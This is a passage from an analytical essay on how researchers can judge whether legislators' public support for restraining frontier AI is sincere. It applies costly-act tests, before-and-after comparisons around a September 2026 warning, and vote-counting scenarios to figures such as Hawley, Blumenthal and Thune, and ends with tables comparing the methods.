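Defying one's own party can be riskier for a politician than defying a donor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. The White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia then unseated a senator (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). President Trump had already made clear that he opposed state AI laws, so Fiefia could expect opposition, and few Utah Republicans who were unconcerned about AI would have invited it. But the name he gave the bill, the AI Transparency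 Act, suggests that it was the mildest kind of measure, and he may have judged correctly that his voters would side with him against Washington and the technology companies.

The main weakness of costly-act tests is that the act may also benefit the policymaker. Observers usually see the backlash, such as an angry letter or an attack ad, more easily than the gain. No sitting member of Congress seems to have supported a pause on AI and clearly lost money or party backing for it. Sanders and Casar come closest to having something to lose, but neither depends on the industry's goodwill.

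### The same people before and after September

A sudden event changes what many officials know at the same moment, so a researcher can compare each official's position before and after it. Coxon's warning in September 2026 looks like a good opportunity. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September, so there is an earlier record to compare with.

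Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, showed the most striking change. He was not among the 21 members whom Roe had found taking artificial general intelligence seriously in January. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that by 14 September he was calling to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a potential catastrophe. This shows support for restraint, but he did not specify a mechanism that would place his position on a particular rung.

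The warnings may have changed his mind. But they also reached his voters and the members who elect him as leader. Two days earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had themselves asked for a slower pace, which made his call safer. Members of Congress often change position for electoral reasons, and they regularly take up issues that their defeated challengers had raised.

Kight and colleagues noted that the alarm was mostly among Democrats, although both parties had heard the same warnings. Roe's January list contained ten members of each party, so there is no sign that Republicans in Congress had been less aware of how powerful AI might become. If the warnings had worked only by informing people, the reaction would probably have been more even. Trump was posting that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president, which may have led some Republicans to stay quiet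 and some Democrats to speak up. The parties could also differ sincerely, perhaps because Republicans trust Anthropic's employees less. The public statements don't show which explanation is right.

A researcher could better separate belief from positioning by grouping legislators according to how much they need voters' support. Suppose the share favoring restraint rose from 5% to 35% among legislators in close races, and from 5% to 15% among those in safe seats or about to retire. The second group's 10-point rise is unlikely to come from fear of losing the next election. That fear probably explains most of the 20-point difference between the two groups' increases, though legislators in close races may also have paid more attention to the news.

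If policymakers' beliefs have changed, the change should last after voters have moved on, and it should lead to action as well as words. The evidence from September looks weaker by this test. At the end of the month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. But leaders control the schedule, so the lack of action doesn't show that individual members had changed only their words.

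### Three records

Researchers can apply several of these tests to one legislator's record. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and John Thune all have records on frontier AI that begin before September 2026.

| | Hawley (R) | Blumenthal (D) | Thune (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bills | Licensing proposal in 2023, testing bill in 2025 | The same two | Years of work on AI legislation |
| Vote to delete the state-law moratorium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
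| Words in September 2026 | Wants "a little more process" around testing | Recent hacking by AI agents has removed doubts about the danger | "I do think that the threats are real" |
| Acts in September 2026 | Asks leaders for a vote on testing | The same | Negotiates his own bill, holds no vote on one |
| Highest rung backed | Licensing | Licensing | Power to block |

Hawley and Blumenthal have put their names to the same texts for three years. Their interest began long before AI risk could win either of them many votes, and it continued after a change of president. It also continued through the September panic without either of them taking a stronger position, which suggests that neither simply follows the news.

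Sponsoring a testing bill is stronger evidence of worry about AI from Hawley than from Blumenthal, because a Republican takes a greater political risk by doing it. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying Politico, described Hawley's "populist push" on AI as exposing a split with the president. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability that a senator is worried about AI starts at 20%. If worried Democrats are three times as likely as unworried ones to sponsor the bill, Blumenthal's sponsorship raises the probability to 43%. If worried Republicans are 15 times as likely as unworried ones to sponsor it, Hawley's raises it to 79%.

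The "populist" label also suggests that Hawley may be positioning himself politically. He has attacked large technology companies for years, and a senator who expects Republican voters to turn against AI could act the same way without fearing superintelligence. He won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030, so any political damage at home has time to fade. Both men are probably worried about advanced AI, but neither record shows support for a pause. Since 2023, both have moved from supporting licensing to supporting the weaker requirement of testing.

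Thune's record is less consistent. On 14 September he told reporters that "guardrails" for frontier AI made sense to him, but he urged a "light touch" and complained that some people always talk about the worst case. Nine days later he said the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The draft he was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block unsafe models, which goes further than Hawley's bill. But Thune, who as majority leader has more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, gave no floor time to Hawley's bill or to his own.

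Thune may be saying enough to look responsible without wanting a law. Or he may want one but think Hawley's bill is badly designed, and be trying to win the president's support before forcing Republicans to choose. His long work on the subject supports the second explanation, while the stalled talks support the first. The change in his words between the two dates is weak evidence either way, because "threats" could mean cyberattacks as easily as extinction. If Trump accepted some form of guardrails and Thune still held no vote, the first explanation would become much more likely.

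### Does sincerity matter?

A practical reader may object that advocates and forecasters should count public positions and ignore motives. Insincere votes count the same as sincere ones toward passing a bill, and Bernhard and Sulkin's work on broken cosponsorships suggests that public positions also bind the people who take them.

Votes can't be used to distinguish belief from positioning when a position is popular and nobody important opposes it, because sincere and insincere supporters will vote alike. Nearly every senator voted the same way on the state-law moratorium, for example.

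Supporting a pause on AI would soon become politically difficult. Suppose 230 House members publicly support one, 120 because they believe in it and 110 because it's popular. If nothing changes, it passes with 12 votes more than the 218 it needs. Now suppose AI companies threaten to move abroad, the stock market falls and the president promises to support primary challengers. If 90% of the believers and half of the others still vote for the pause, it gets 163 votes and fails by 55. A count of public positions taken before the pressure began would have been 230 in both cases.

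At least one California state senator stopped supporting SB 1047 after large companies came out against it. This could mean the earlier support was positioning, but a sincere supporter can also change her mind or give in to pressure.

Matsusaka's findings also support the reply. He concluded that legislators mostly follow their own ideology when they vote, largely regardless of what their constituents want on the issue. If so, a position a member adopted only to please constituents is a poor guide to her vote. But ideology in such studies means a general place between left and right, which reveals little about a member's views on AI, as Hawley and Cruz show.

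Insincere opposition is equally fragile. A Republican who opposes restraint only because the president does could change sides quickly under a different president, so a count of public positions may also understate how much support a pause could eventually get. Sincerity therefore matters more for forecasting a vote that is several years away or that powerful groups will fight over than for counting votes for next week.

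### The methods compared

In the table, "highest rung tested" means the strongest policy on the ladder for which the method has produced evidence about officials and frontier AI, even if only from a few people.

| Method | Who is covered | What the act costs | Private? | Highest rung tested | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite survey | Those who reply, often under 10% | Time | Usually | Transparency, perhaps testing | Worried officials are more willing to reply |
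| List experiment or randomized response | Those who reply, with hundreds needed | Time | Yes, even from the researcher | None | Respondents misreport or ignore the rules |
| Confidential interview | A few, often from the researcher's contacts | Time | Yes, except from the interviewer | None | The official wants to please the interviewer |
| Advocate's briefing | Those who accept a meeting | Time | Partly | Ban, but with no published count of supporters | Politeness, or the briefing itself |
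| Speeches and posts | Most members of Congress | Usually little | No | Ban, in a few members' statements | The statement suits the audience |
| Cosponsorship | Any member of the chamber | Little if the bill is going nowhere | No | Pause, licensing and ban | The signer cares about another part of the bill |
| Pledge or questionnaire | Those who choose to sign or answer | Little, unless the position is unpopular | No | None clearly; the British statement asks for binding regulation | The signer wants an endorsement |
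| Roll-call vote | Nearly every legislator | High if the result is close | No | Somewhat above testing, in California | Leaders chose the question |
| Answers compared with votes | Those who answered and later voted | The cost of the vote | Not if answers are published | None | The questionnaire was too crude |
| Last-term test | Departing members | Less than for members who are staying | No | Testing, in one bill | The member wants a job |
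| Costly act | The few who perform it | High, if the test is to work | No | Testing | The official expects a hidden gain |
| Before-and-after test | Members with a record on both sides of the event | Less as alarm spreads | No | A call to slow development, with no mechanism | Officials are following their voters |
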